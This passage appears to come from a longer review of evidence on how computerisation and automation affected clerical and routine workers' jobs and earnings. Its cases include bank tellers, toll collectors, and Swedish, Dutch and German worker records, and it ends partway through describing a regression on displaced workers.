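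Total local employment rose, but the gains went mainly to college-educated women. The effect on other workers' pay is less clear. Dillender and Forsythe report that wages fell for those with and without degrees, whereas NBER's summary of their paper describes a modest positive effect on local wages.

A job advertisement describes the person a firm wants to hire, but it does not show whether the firm trained its current secretary to use the software or replaced her with a graduate. Higher pay for graduates in office jobs is therefore compatible with quite bad outcomes for existing workers who could not meet the new requirements.

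### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In many routine occupations employment fell while wages rose, though one would expect both to fall when a machine takes over part of a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this by looking at which part of the job the machine took over.

When computers take over the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise. Fewer people are qualified to do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If they take over the harder tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls and employment can grow.

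An accounting clerk might spend mornings copying figures and afternoons tracing errors. If software takes over the copying, the clerk traces errors all day, and a beginner who can only copy is no longer employable in that job. An inventory clerk, by contrast, might be valued for knowing what is on every shelf. If a computer tracks the stock, a newcomer with a scanner can do most of the job.

Computers transformed both occupations, with opposite results. The first two rows of the table come from *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), and the other rows are calculated from them.

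| Change since 1980 | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | +39% | −13% |
| Employment | −32% | +175% |
| Workers now for every 100 at the start | 68 | 275 |
| Hourly pay now for every $10 at the start | $13.90 | $8.70 |
| Combined hourly pay of the whole occupation (start = 100) | 95 | 239 |

The combined hourly pay of accounting clerks barely changed, but employers had a third fewer of them. The combined hourly pay of inventory clerks more than doubled, even though their average hourly wage fell.

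These averages cover whoever held the job at the time, so they do not mean that a clerk working in 1980 got a 39 percent raise. Average pay can rise simply because the lowest-paid people leave, but that alone can't explain a rise this large, since the 32 who left would have had to earn, on average, only about an eighth as much as the 68 who stayed. Some combination of raises and better-qualified recruits must account for much of the increase, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

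It is just as hard to tell from the job losses what happened to individual workers. A 32 percent fall over 38 years is about 1 percent a year. In the offices Weinberg studied, nearly 8 percent of staff quit each year, and a clerk who was 25 in 1980 was 63 by 2018. Resignations and retirements could have accounted for the whole decline if it had been spread evenly across employers. It almost certainly wasn't, and a firm that computerised its accounts in a single year may have had to lay people off while others were still hiring.

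Job growth is a misleading measure of how experienced inventory clerks fared. Their occupation was growing fast, so they had little reason to fear unemployment, but they faced competition from people who no longer needed that experience to do the work. Workers in that position can lose earnings without being displaced.

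## Job counts and employers' records: bank tellers and toll collectors

Discussions of bank tellers and toll collectors also rely mostly on job counts. Both occupations come up constantly in arguments about automation, tellers because they are often said to have survived the cash machine and toll collectors because electronic tolls eliminated their jobs. There is little evidence on what happened to individual workers. It includes a household survey that reached former bank staff within about a year of leaving their jobs, interviews and staff records from a few banks, and payroll records for 74 toll collectors. None of these sources has a comparison group, so none can be used to measure an earnings loss.

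### Cash machines and the number of branches

According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the first American cash machine opened at a Long Island bank branch in 1969, and the country had about 100,000 of them by 1990 and 400,000 by the mid-2010s. The number of tellers stayed about the same over those decades, rising slightly, though President Obama cited cash machines in 2011 as an example of machines doing work that people used to do.

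James Bessen of Boston University's law school explained why in *Toil and Technology* (2015), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Handling cash also became less important to tellers' work, while knowing customers well enough to sell them other services became more important.

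The number of teller jobs equals the number of branches times the average number of tellers per branch, so multiplying the two shows how far new branches offset the jobs lost to the machines. The table starts from 100 urban branches.

| | Branches | Tellers per branch | Tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2004 | 143 | 13 | 1,859 |
| 2004, if no branches had opened | 100 | 13 | 1,300 |
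| 2004, if staffing had not changed | 143 | 20 | 2,860 |

The new branches replaced most, but not all, of the lost jobs. Branch numbers would have had to rise by 54 percent to keep urban teller jobs level, so the slight national increase must have come partly from elsewhere, such as smaller towns.

Bessen argues that automation can add jobs when demand is elastic, meaning that customers buy a lot more as the price falls. His example, in a column carried by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, is nineteenth-century weaving. Machines took over 98 percent of the labour in a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers grew, which required output to grow more than fiftyfold. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, found that American occupations that used computers had grown faster since 1980 than those that did not, even when the work was highly routine. But they grew partly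 at the expense of other occupations, whose workers would have needed new skills to follow the jobs.

The teller story is weakest in explaining why banks opened new branches. Many states were relaxing their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, as Conversable Economist points out, so banks might have expanded even without ATMs. In *The Decline of Bank Branching*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025) treat deregulation as the main cause of the earlier expansion.

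The number of jobs lost to the machines depends on why the new branches opened. If every new branch opened because of the machines, the right comparison is with the 2,000 tellers of 1988, and the machines eliminated 141 jobs. If deregulation would have produced all the same branches anyway, the right comparison is with 2,860 tellers, and the machines eliminated 1,001. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a bank newly free to open branches will open more of them if each needs fewer staff. A stable count of tellers is compatible with either extreme.

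### Where bank staff went in the 1990s

The number of tellers held steady over a period that included several years of falling bank employment. Employment in US banking peaked at about 1.5 million in 1989 and was more than 6 percent lower by 1996, according to *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Craig 1997). Craig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, attributed the decline to technology, mostly by ruling out other causes. Demand for banking was growing, and mergers seemed to reduce employment by only 1 or 2 percent at the banks involved.

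Craig then looked at where the staff had gone. Every March, a large government survey asks people which industry they worked in longest during the previous year and what they are doing now. Craig studied the 11,560 people who answered "banking" between 1988 and 1996.

| Situation in March | Share of the previous year's bank staff |
|---|---|
| Working in banking | 78.1% |
| Working in another industry | 13.5% |
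| Unemployed | 2.2% |
| Neither working nor looking for work | 6.1% |

More than a fifth of the staff were no longer working in banking, while the industry was losing only about 1 percent of its jobs each year. Banks could therefore have made all their cuts by not filling some vacancies, as Weinberg's offices did in the 1950s. Most of the leavers had jobs, spread across many industries. Only about a tenth were unemployed according to these figures, although Craig gives the share as a sixth in his text. He thought retirement and family care would normally account for about as many people leaving the labour force, but those who left may also include people who had given up looking for work.

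More than half of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 26 weeks, and most were still looking for another job in banking. This group equaled over 1 percent of all bank staff, about the same as the yearly fall in jobs. The survey does not show that these were the people whose work had disappeared, but most leavers can adjust easily while a few stay unemployed for a long time.

The survey covers everyone who worked in a bank, from tellers to programmers, and does not separate people who chose to leave from those who lost their jobs. It also has no data on what they earned afterward. Craig noted that it could not show how many middle-aged managers had retired early.

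### Inside the banks

Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues (2001), in *It's Not Just the ATMs*, carried out interviews at two American banks over three years in the late 1990s. Restructuring and new technology raised the earnings of college-educated staff. The results for tellers differed between the banks because their managers had different plans for lower-skilled jobs. Hunter and colleagues concluded that technology gives managers an opportunity to redesign work but does not determine what happens to jobs and pay. The study covers only two banks, so it cannot show how often managers' choices benefited tellers.

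Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, found much the same in one building. They studied the cheque-processing centre of a large American bank, which they called Cabot Bank, using 25 interviews, about 20 hours of observation and the bank's records of pay and productivity. In 1994 the bank began photographing its cheques so clerks could view them on a screen, and installed software that could read the amounts. Two departments on different floors used the system.

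Downstairs, staff processed ordinary deposits. At first, each proof machine operator removed the staples from a bundle of cheques, typed in the amounts, checked the total against the deposit slip and looked for any error. One person did all of this, perhaps because passing paper between workers was slow. Once the cheques were on screen, managers split the job into three. Preparers removed staples, keyers typed the amounts that the software could not read, and image balancers traced the errors.

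Upstairs, staff dealt with exceptions, such as overdrafts, cancelled cheques and doubtful signatures. The work had been divided among specialists, so three clerks might each search the same box for the same cheque. Managers asked the clerks what would help, and the clerks said they wanted to handle every problem on a customer's account. So managers merged the specialist jobs into one.

| | Deposits (downstairs) | Exceptions (upstairs) |
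|---|---|---|
| Staff before | 67 per million cheques | 650 for 65,000 exceptions a day |
| Staff after | 53 per million cheques | 470 for 65,000 exceptions a day |
| Change in staff needed | −21% | −28% |
| Jobs | One job became three | Several jobs became one |
| Average hourly pay before | $10.03 | $10.64 |
| Hourly pay in 1998 | $9.51 for preparers, $11.00 for image balancers, up to $13.50 for keyers | $13.50 on average |
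| Layoffs | None | None |

All pay figures are in 1998 dollars. Two-thirds of the staff cuts upstairs came from the reorganisation, which took the department from 650 staff to 530 before the new technology arrived. The researchers suspected that the prospect of the technology had made the reorganisation worthwhile.

The bank avoided layoffs in different ways on each floor. Upstairs, about 30 percent of the 650 staff left each year. That was about 195 people a year, more than the 180 posts the bank removed over about two years. Downstairs, the number of cheques rose from 1 million a night to 2.8 million, so the department grew from 67 workers in 1988 to 148 in 1998. It would have needed about 188 if productivity had not improved.

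But that growth came largely from buying smaller banks, and the study, like Weinberg's, did not cover other offices that may have lost work as a result.

Operators who stayed downstairs could end up earning more or less than before. Most became image balancers after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague. That job paid about 10 percent more than their old one, according to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the researchers' account for general readers. A preparer earned about 5 percent less than an operator had.

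Average pay upstairs appears to have risen by 27 percent, from $10.64 to $13.50, but this is probably not the raise a typical clerk received. In the journal article, the first figure covers only the junior four-fifths of the staff and the second seems to cover the whole department, whereas the Boston Fed version gives both as the pay of junior staff. The staff had also changed, as it had among the accounting clerks. About 30 percent left each year, so many of those included in the $13.50 average must have been newer hires, and managers had started to favour college graduates. But most of the clerks who completed the 80 hours of training did move up a pay grade.

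High-school graduates had held almost all of the 180 posts that disappeared. The next high-school graduates had fewer openings and stronger competition for them. The study has no information on where the departing clerks went.

### Phones and the closing of branches

Bessen's mechanism depends on growth in the number of branches, and that growth stopped. The United States had more than 90,000 bank branches in 2010 and about 20,000 fewer by 2023, as Narayanan and colleagues show in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (2025), a summary of their research. Banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020.

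Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010, according to Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, an analysis for the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job advertisements and career histories. A fall of about 22 percent in the number of branches would account for roughly 70 percent of that decline, and fewer tellers per branch for the rest. This split is approximate because the branch figures cover only banks, while credit unions also employ tellers.

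The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* (2026) gives the latest official count, 339,200 jobs in 2025, with median pay of $43,030 a year. The bureau projects 294,500 jobs in 2035, a fall of 13 percent. It expects online banking to close more branches, and video kiosks and more capable cash machines to reduce the number of tellers in those that remain. It also projects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or change occupation, while the number of jobs falls by about 4,500 a year. Nationally, normal departures would be more than enough to absorb the decline, but that is little help to a teller whose branch closes in a town with no other bank.

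In *The Decline of Bank Branching*, Narayanan and colleagues link the closures to how branches make money. Banks profit from deposits by paying less interest than customers could get elsewhere. Customers who bank by phone can move their money easily, so they are less likely to accept a poor rate, and they care less about having a branch nearby. A branch full of such customers earns less, and the bank risks less by closing it. Banks recently closed about 5 percent of their branches a year in areas where customers were most sensitive to interest rates, compared with under 2 percent where they were least sensitive.

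The researchers compared branches of the same bank in the same year, so a bank's general cost-cutting cannot explain the pattern. However, they did not observe how each branch's customers did their banking. They predicted sensitivity to interest rates from local residents' age, income, education and share ownership, which could affect closures in other ways. Mobile phone location records offer some support, since people in the more financially sophisticated areas visited branches less often.

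The decline has changed how people use the teller example. In *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) responded to US Vice President J. D. Vance, who had said that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. Oks, a researcher at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that replacing workers takes much more than automating their tasks. Schickling (2026) drew a similar distinction a few months later in *Vanguard Chief Economist*. Cash machines automated one task of a bank visit, whereas mobile banking made most visits unnecessary. The share of customers who mainly used branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025.

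Stephen Moore's *Fears Over AI Stealing Jobs* (2026), published in The New York Sun in the same month as Schickling's article, repeated the older version of the story, in which the machine counted the money and the teller's remaining work became more valuable.

Oks and Schickling are right that the reassuring version of the story stops too early, but the smartphone was not the only cause of the decline that followed. Schickling's figures show that 64 percent of customers already relied mainly on something other than a branch in 2007, the year the first iPhone went on sale. Banks kept adding branches for three more years. Schickling also credits a law from 2000 that made electronic signatures valid, and Narayanan and colleagues cite research suggesting that low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis made deposits less profitable. The smartphone seems to have completed a shift that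 cash machines, telephone banking and websites had begun.

Both also draw conclusions about workers that the job counts cannot support. Schickling writes that the cash machine posed little threat to a mid-career teller in the 1980s, and that banks later hired more loan officers, credit analysts and fraud specialists. That may be true, but tellers rarely got such jobs in the period Kiernan studied. Nearly two-thirds of tellers were promoted within three years, but often only to a post such as senior teller, and just 4 percent moved into better-paid occupations such as loan officer. Education was often the barrier, because 83 percent of tellers have no bachelor's degree and most of the better jobs normally require one.

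Some of the decline may also reflect changed job titles. Banks have created "universal bankers", who serve customers at the counter but also open accounts and sell loans. If a bank promotes a teller into such a job, the official count of tellers falls even though nobody has left the branch. Pay for universal bankers and the similar "relationship bankers" has fallen from nearly $70,000 a year when the jobs first appeared in the early 2010s to a median of about $52,000 now.

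Job advertisements for tellers have dropped by almost two-thirds since 2010, more than twice as fast as teller employment. Banks seem to have shrunk the occupation largely by hiring less, which would have spared many existing tellers from layoffs. But advertisements for tellers would also drop if banks gave the jobs new titles, and Kiernan's figures do not show what happened to tellers after a branch closed.

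### Toll collectors

A bank teller who no longer handles cash can still open accounts or sell loans, but a toll collector has little else to do once tolling is automatic. What happens to toll collectors therefore depends mainly on what the employer offers instead.

Massachusetts removed the last toll booths from the Massachusetts Turnpike and Boston's Tobin Bridge in 2016, when they had 446 staff. Tournas describes what the state offered these workers in *After the toll booths, where did the toll collectors go?*, a short study for the Pioneer Institute, a Boston think tank. Staff could choose a cash payment, and those eligible could retire early with an incentive. Others could train for different work in public transport, and the state put people it could not retrain on a priority list for other jobs.

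Almost two years later, Tournas searched a public database of state salaries for the former collectors. To avoid confusing people with the same name, she looked only at the 74 with unusual names, about 17 percent of the staff. She counted 54 as retired. Another 19 had moved to other jobs in the state's transport department, mostly operating maintenance equipment or assisting engineers. Excluding overtime, they earned less than before.

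The number who retired is less certain than it looks. A state payroll shows that someone has left but not what they did next, so a collector who took a job with a private company could look the same as one who stopped working. It also doesn't show how many of the 54 would have retired around then anyway, which greatly affects the estimate of how much money collectors lost. Someone on $63,000 who stops work five years early gives up $315,000 in pay, partly offset by a pension and the incentive, while someone who was about to retire gives up almost nothing and may end up with more money.

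Massachusetts toll collectors in the lower grade earned an average of $63,000 in 2015. Those in the higher grade averaged $73,834, and many collectors made over $100,000 with overtime. Private employers pay far less for similar skills. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median cashier earned $32,880 in 2025, about half of the lower-grade collectors' 2015 average, without adjusting for inflation. The median bank teller earned about two-thirds of that average.

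Most of a collector's pay therefore came from working for that particular employer, rather than from a skill that other employers would pay for. Public agencies often set wages through union agreements and reward long service, and a collector who leaves loses those advantages. This is why transfers within the agency were so valuable, and why even a successful transfer could mean a pay cut. For the same reason, a collector could find a new job within a week and still earn much less.

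Notice also matters, because it gives people time to train, save or wait for a vacancy. Collectors on the Pennsylvania Turnpike got less notice than they had expected. The turnpike had planned to end cash tolls in late 2021, but it stopped taking cash in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and that June its commission voted to lay off about 500 toll staff. The New York State Thruway ended cash tolls that November. Anyone from either road who needed other work in 2020 faced a much weaker job market than the Massachusetts collectors had in 2016, so a simple comparison of the three groups would reflect the pandemic as much as the help their employers gave them.

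## Career records of workers in declining occupations and automating firms

The search for former toll collectors in Massachusetts could find only people who stayed on the state's payroll. Register data cover every employer, so researchers can track the later earnings of everyone who held a certain kind of job before a technology arrived, including those who never lost it. These earnings reflect the effects of transfers, smaller raises and early retirement as well as layoffs.

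The average loss also depends on which workers a study counts. Suppose new software affects 100 clerks. Ten lose their jobs and earn 30 percent less over the next decade, and the other 90 lose nothing. The average loss is 3 percent among all 100 clerks but 30 percent among those laid off.

### Swedish workers whose occupations later shrank

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013. They identified declining occupations by comparing the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the Occupational Outlook Handbook, a US government guide. They counted an occupation as declining if its American employment had fallen by more than a quarter between 1984 and 2016, then matched the list to Swedish job codes. The list includes typists and office telephone operators, as well as many factory jobs. In 1985, about 13 percent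 of Swedish employees worked in an occupation that later declined.

Using American data for Swedish workers has two advantages. Later Swedish job codes were too broad to separate typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. The old handbook also contained employment forecasts, so the researchers could compare people in occupations whose prospects had looked similar at the time.

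The main sample is 877,324 people who were 25 to 36 in 1985, and so still below the usual retirement age in 2013. The researchers compared workers in declining occupations with others of the same sex, age, schooling, county and 1985 pay. A stricter comparison also accounted for the occupation's normal career pay, its forecast growth, and the worker's industry and broad type of occupation.

| Difference for workers who started in a declining occupation | Compared with similar people | Compared with similar people in similar jobs |
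|---|---|---|
| Jobs in their occupation by 2013 | About 33% fewer | About 20% fewer |
| Total earnings over 28 years | −347,000 kronor (−5.0%) | −126,000 kronor (−1.8%) |
| Earnings loss in years of starting pay | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Years in employment | −0.49 (−2.1%) | −0.19 (−0.8%) |
| Chance of still being in the same occupation in 2013 | −11 points | −4.5 points |

The kronor are in 2014 prices. The employment loss in the stricter comparison is not clearly distinguishable from zero.

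Each column has a drawback. In the first, an earnings gap opens almost immediately after 1985, before most of the decline, so part of the gap probably reflects other differences between the jobs. The second removes more of those differences, but it compares occupations whose fortunes differed less, so it should show a smaller loss.

Edin and colleagues treat 2 to 5 percent as an upper limit on the average loss, because new technology probably raised the pay of the comparison workers. However, the estimate could be too low if people leaving declining occupations crowded into similar ones and held down pay there. When the researchers excluded groups of related occupations in which some declined and others did not, the estimated losses rose to between 3 and 6 percent, so crowding may matter a little.

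They also looked separately at declines that the handbooks linked to technology, which covered about three-fifths of the affected workers. The losses were similar.

### Why the average loss was small

Most people change occupation over a long career anyway. Only 29 percent of the Swedish sample were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, though the rest includes people who had stopped working. A typist who became an office manager in 1990 lost little when typing jobs later disappeared.

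Occupations also declined gradually enough for workers to leave before they had to. Where the fall in an occupation's employment was 10 percent larger, its workers earned only about 1 percent less over their careers, but they were 7 to 10 percent less likely to stay in it. The losses grew during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s, when moving to other work was harder.

Results also differed widely around the average between workers who were well paid for their occupation in 1985 and those who were not. The table adds up the separate estimates for each third of the pay ranking within an occupation. Each cell gives the result compared with similar people first, then with similar people in similar jobs.

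| Pay rank within the occupation in 1985 | Change in earnings over 28 years (thousand kronor) | Change in years employed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −665 / −448 | −1.4 / −1.2 |
| Middle third | −323 / −98 | −0.3 / 0.0 |
| Highest third | −91 / +137 | +0.2 / +0.5 |

The lowest third lost around 8 to 11 percent of their career earnings. In the stricter comparison, their loss is large enough to account for the entire average loss. The estimates for the highest third are imprecise, so their apparent gain may not be real.

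Low yearly pay can mean low hourly pay or short hours. The Swedish records do not include hours, so some of the lowest-paid third were probably part-timers rather than weak performers. The pattern remained when the researchers ranked people after adjusting for sex, age and region.

### The typist and the cashier

Edin and colleagues use a model in which people choose between two occupations, such as typist and cashier, to explain why the lowest-paid workers would not necessarily lose most. If workers can switch freely, the best typists should lose most, because they were exceptional at typing but may be only average cashiers, while the worst typists had little to lose.

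The Swedish records show the opposite, so the researchers added two complications. Changing jobs takes time, and less time for people who are good at the new job. Some workers also lose their jobs involuntarily. The expected loss for worker $i$ is:

$$l_i = l_i^{\text{stay}} - p_i\,(l_i^{\text{stay}} - l_i^{\text{switch}})$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of changing occupation, and the other two terms are the losses from staying and from switching.

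Suppose any typist who stays loses 10 percent of her pay. A strong typist has a 60 percent chance of moving to a job in which she loses only 4 percent, so her expected loss is 6.4 percent. A weaker typist moves only if her employer dismisses her. If she has a 30 percent chance of being dismissed and would then lose 20 percent, her expected loss is 13 percent. In this example, whether switching reduces a typist's loss depends on whether she chooses to switch.

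Differences in who left declining occupations give some support for this. The lowest-paid and highest-paid thirds of workers were both more likely to leave than the middle third, though the evidence for the highest-paid third is weaker. The difference between the lowest-paid and middle thirds also weakens after adjusting for sex, age and region.

### Unemployment, retraining and early retirement

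Swedish records of unemployment and state-run retraining begin in 1992. Over the next 22 years, the lowest-paid third spent about 63 more days unemployed and ten more days in retraining than comparable workers. This extra time accounts for about a fifth of the employment they lost. They could have spent the rest on unregistered job search, in private courses or outside the labour force.

Few people retrained because their occupation declined. Starting in a declining occupation raised the chance of ever entering a state retraining programme by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, or 9 to 27 percent. This implies that about 13 in 100 workers overall entered one at some point. Many of them would have done so even if their occupation had not declined.

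Retirement mattered more for people who were 37 to 48 in 1985. Those in declining occupations retired on average about four months earlier than similar people, or about seven weeks earlier in the stricter comparison. Earlier retirement accounts for roughly half of the employment they lost. Edin and colleagues do not report how many people retired early, so the four-month average could mean that everyone retired slightly earlier or that one worker in nine retired three years earlier.

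People who were already 49 to 60 in 1985 lost little, since most retired before their occupation had shrunk very far.

### Dutch firms that automated

An occupation shrinks over decades, but a single employer can automate in a year. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses Dutch records to study how a firm's automation affects its staff.

Dutch firms report what they pay outside specialists for automation services. According to Bessen and colleagues' 2020 draft, this spending covers technologies such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The draft covers 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016. The typical firm spent very little, with a median of 0.16 percent of its other costs, but spending sometimes jumped for a year. The researchers used these jumps to date automation:

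$$\text{spike}_{j\tau} = \mathbf{1}\left\{\frac{AC_{j\tau}}{\overline{TC}_j} \geq 3 \times \frac{\overline{AC}_{j,\,t\neq\tau}}{\overline{TC}_j}\right\}$$

- $AC_{j\tau}$ is what firm $j$ spent on automation in year $\tau$.
- $\overline{AC}_{j,\,t\neq\tau}$ is its average automation spending in all other years.
- $\overline{TC}_j$ is its average yearly operating cost, leaving out automation.

A firm with operating costs of €10 million might normally spend €30,000 a year on automation, or 0.3 percent of its costs. If it spends €100,000 in 2008, the share rises to 1 percent, more than three times the usual level, and 2008 counts as a spike. Spending of €80,000 would not qualify. If a firm had several spikes, the researchers used the largest. About 29 percent of firms had at least one spike.

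The researchers used differences in when firms automated, rather than comparing automating firms with others. Automating firms generally grow faster, as Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) report in *Automation*, a guide for policymakers, so that comparison would make automation look good for workers. The method still misses firms that automate steadily, and the date of a payment may not be the date a machine starts work, but these problems are less serious than the bias it avoids.

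The study followed workers who had been with their firm for at least three years. Over five years, they lost an average of 9 percent of one year's earnings, or about 23 working days' pay. They were more likely to leave the firm and then worked fewer days, but daily wages changed little for those in work. The 2020 draft also reports that benefits replaced only part of the lost pay and that older workers became more likely to retire early.

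The average includes everyone who kept working as before. If 1 in 20 incumbents bore the whole loss, each would have lost 1.8 years' pay. The actual share affected is unknown, but it must be at least about 2 in 100, because nobody can lose much more than five years' pay in five years.

Losses were larger for older workers, people with a middle level of education and employees of smaller firms. Small firms have fewer other jobs to offer, which may explain why their employees lost more. The education result is less certain because the 2020 draft had education records for only a small and unrepresentative part of the workforce. *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, a paper on Portuguese firms, also cites another Dutch study that found losses among the least educated instead.

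### Why computers produced no similar loss

Bessen and colleagues found no such loss after firms invested in computers. This seems to be good news for office workers, who mostly use computers, though some of the possible explanations are less reassuring than others.

The most favourable explanation is that computers usually help people do their jobs, while firms buy automation services to take over particular processes. In their guide for policymakers, Bessen and colleagues distinguish technologies that replace human work from those that extend what people can do. A firm may also buy computers because it is hiring, in which case a jump in spending would coincide with new jobs.

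By 2000 most offices had long since computerised their typing and payroll, so many later computer purchases must have replaced older machines. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a firm brings in its first computer, though the offices Weinberg studied in the 1950s also made that change with very few layoffs.

Another difficulty is that the Dutch accounts count automated customer service as automation, even though it runs on a computer and might take work from an insurer's clerk. Firms in information and communication spent the most on automation per worker, at €1,789 a year, followed by those in professional and technical services. Manufacturing firms spent €1,076. Some of the 9 percent loss may therefore come from office automation.

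The study also excludes banks and insurers, and the Dutch records do not give workers' occupations, so gains for a firm's engineers could hide losses for its clerks. The evidence is good that ordinary computer purchases after 2000 did not harm the average employee, but it is much weaker for clerks.

### German firms that retrained their staff

*Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg, 2023) covers German firms that introduced new technology or reorganised their work. These firms came to need fewer people for routine work relative to abstract work, such as analysis and problem-solving. On average, the affected workers were no more likely to be out of work than unaffected workers, and their earnings grew as fast.

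Battisti and colleagues explain this result by noting that firms offered routine workers retraining for more abstract jobs. They found that many workers moved up this way, in the same company or elsewhere. Firms that trained apprentices and firms with unions did more to upgrade their staff. Employers that already run training schemes can presumably retrain clerks more cheaply, so the results may not apply in countries where such schemes are rare.

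Workers over 55 were the exception. Battisti and colleagues found that change at the firm made them more likely to leave work permanently and reduced their earnings, whatever tasks they had performed. This fits with the Dutch results and with those for telephone operators, the oldest of whom were the most likely to stop working. An employer has less reason to retrain someone who will retire in five years, and the worker has less reason to accept retraining.

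### Comparing the losses

The Swedish and Dutch figures use different units. The Swedish loss was 1.1 to 2.1 years of starting pay over 28 years, or about 4 to 7.5 percent of starting pay per year. The Dutch loss was 0.09 years' pay over five years, or 1.8 percent of a year's pay per year.

The Swedish workers probably lost more because their whole occupation was shrinking. A Dutch worker who left an automating firm could look for the same job at another firm, while typing jobs in Sweden were disappearing everywhere. The length of the follow-up also matters, because earnings losses in the stricter Swedish comparison appeared only after five to ten years, and a five-year study would have missed them.

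Both averages are smaller than the losses of people who were laid off. Most exposed workers never lose their jobs. *Automatic Reaction* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, found that automation displaced far fewer workers than mass layoffs did, and more gradually.

Even these losses would not show up in a firm's headcount. In *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), Bessen, Goos and colleagues found that employment growth at automating firms slowed markedly around the time they automated, although these firms grew faster than others overall.

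### Leaving routine work or staying in it

Automation could still lower pay for routine work, even though the Dutch study found no change in daily wages. If many firms automate, pay may fall at the comparison firms too, and the Dutch method would not detect it.

*Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) used a survey that has followed the same American families for decades. It found that the wage premium for routine occupations, meaning the extra pay compared with other work for people of similar ability, fell significantly. Over the long run, wages grew faster for workers who left routine jobs than for those who stayed.

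Some of the leavers had moved to less skilled manual work, such as cleaning or serving food. In *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, a review of this research, Cortes (2019) reports that even their wages grew faster than those of workers who stayed. Someone who took a pay cut to change jobs could still earn less than a worker who stayed, because the faster growth started from a lower wage. These results are for men, so they cover few typists or secretaries.

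Cortes found strong evidence that which routine workers moved, and where they went, depended on ability. People also tend to leave when they have a good offer. The outcomes of those who left therefore don't show that any routine worker could have gained by leaving.

Among people in the Swedish records who were still working in 2013, those who had left their 1985 occupation had earned more than those who had stayed. This was true whether or not the occupation had declined, and the gap was not clearly larger in declining occupations. Leavers may therefore do better mainly because of who they are and when they choose to move, rather than because they escaped automation. When the researchers also counted people who were out of work in 2013, leavers had earned less than stayers.

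### Clerical workers in these records

None of these studies reports a separate result for clerks. The Swedish averages mostly describe factory workers. In the main sample, about 61 percent of workers in declining occupations were in manufacturing, and only a quarter were women.

The results for women are the nearest substitute for results on clerks, since most typists and telephone operators were women. Compared with similar people, women in declining occupations lost about one year of employment over the 28 years, while men lost about two months. Their chance of remaining in the same occupation was 22 percentage points lower, against 7 for men. In the stricter comparison, the women's employment loss shrinks to about two and a half months and is not clearly different from zero. These results suggest that clerks lost more working time than the average worker, but do not establish it, because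 the group also includes seamstresses and other factory workers.

American evidence is similar. Much of the fall in routine employment came from men with little education and from women with a middle level of education, who filled many clerical jobs. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2017), in *Disappearing routine jobs*, found that these groups also accounted for a substantial part of the rise in people not working and in low-paid manual jobs. But this research compares successive generations as well as people changing jobs, so it includes later entrants who never held an office job.

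## Studies of laid-off workers: do clerical and routine workers lose more?

Losing a long-held job is costly even when technology is not the cause. Jacobson and colleagues found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left shrinking firms in the 1980s lost an average of 25 percent of their earnings a year over the long term. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up two decades of losses for American men caught in mass layoffs, giving less weight to later years. The men lost 1.4 years of their earlier pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

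These losses are much larger than the average loss among workers at Dutch firms that automated, most of whom kept their jobs. To find out how much technology adds to the losses, researchers compare laid-off workers whose old occupations had changed to different degrees.

### When the old occupation needs new skills

Braxton and Taska (2023) estimate in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in American workers' earnings after job loss.

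They measured technological change using a database of nearly all online job advertisements. For each occupation $o$, they calculated the share of advertisements that asked for computer or software skills, $z_o$, and how much it had grown:

$$\Delta z_o = z_{o,2017} - z_{o,2007}$$

If employers asked for such skills in 40 percent of an occupation's advertisements in 2007 and 65 percent in 2017, the measure is 0.25. According to the *Online Appendix* (2022), the ten occupations with the largest increases include both architects and financial clerks, a group that covers bookkeepers, payroll clerks and bank tellers.

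The two economists then looked at 6,742 displaced workers aged 25 to 65, from the same survey that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for its displacement reports. They estimated this equation:

$$\Delta \ln(\text{Earn}_{i,o,t}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta\tilde{z}_o + \Gamma X_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,o,t}$$

- $\Delta \ln(\text{Earn}_{i,o,t})$ is the change in log earnings between the old job and the new one, for person $i$ displaced from occupation $o$ in year $t$.
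- $\Delta\tilde{z}_o$ is the growth in software requirements, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation across occupations.
- $\beta$ is the extra change in earnings that goes with one more unit.
- $X_{i,t}$ holds other characteristics, with effects $\Gamma$.
- $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{i,o,t}$ is whatever remains unexplained.

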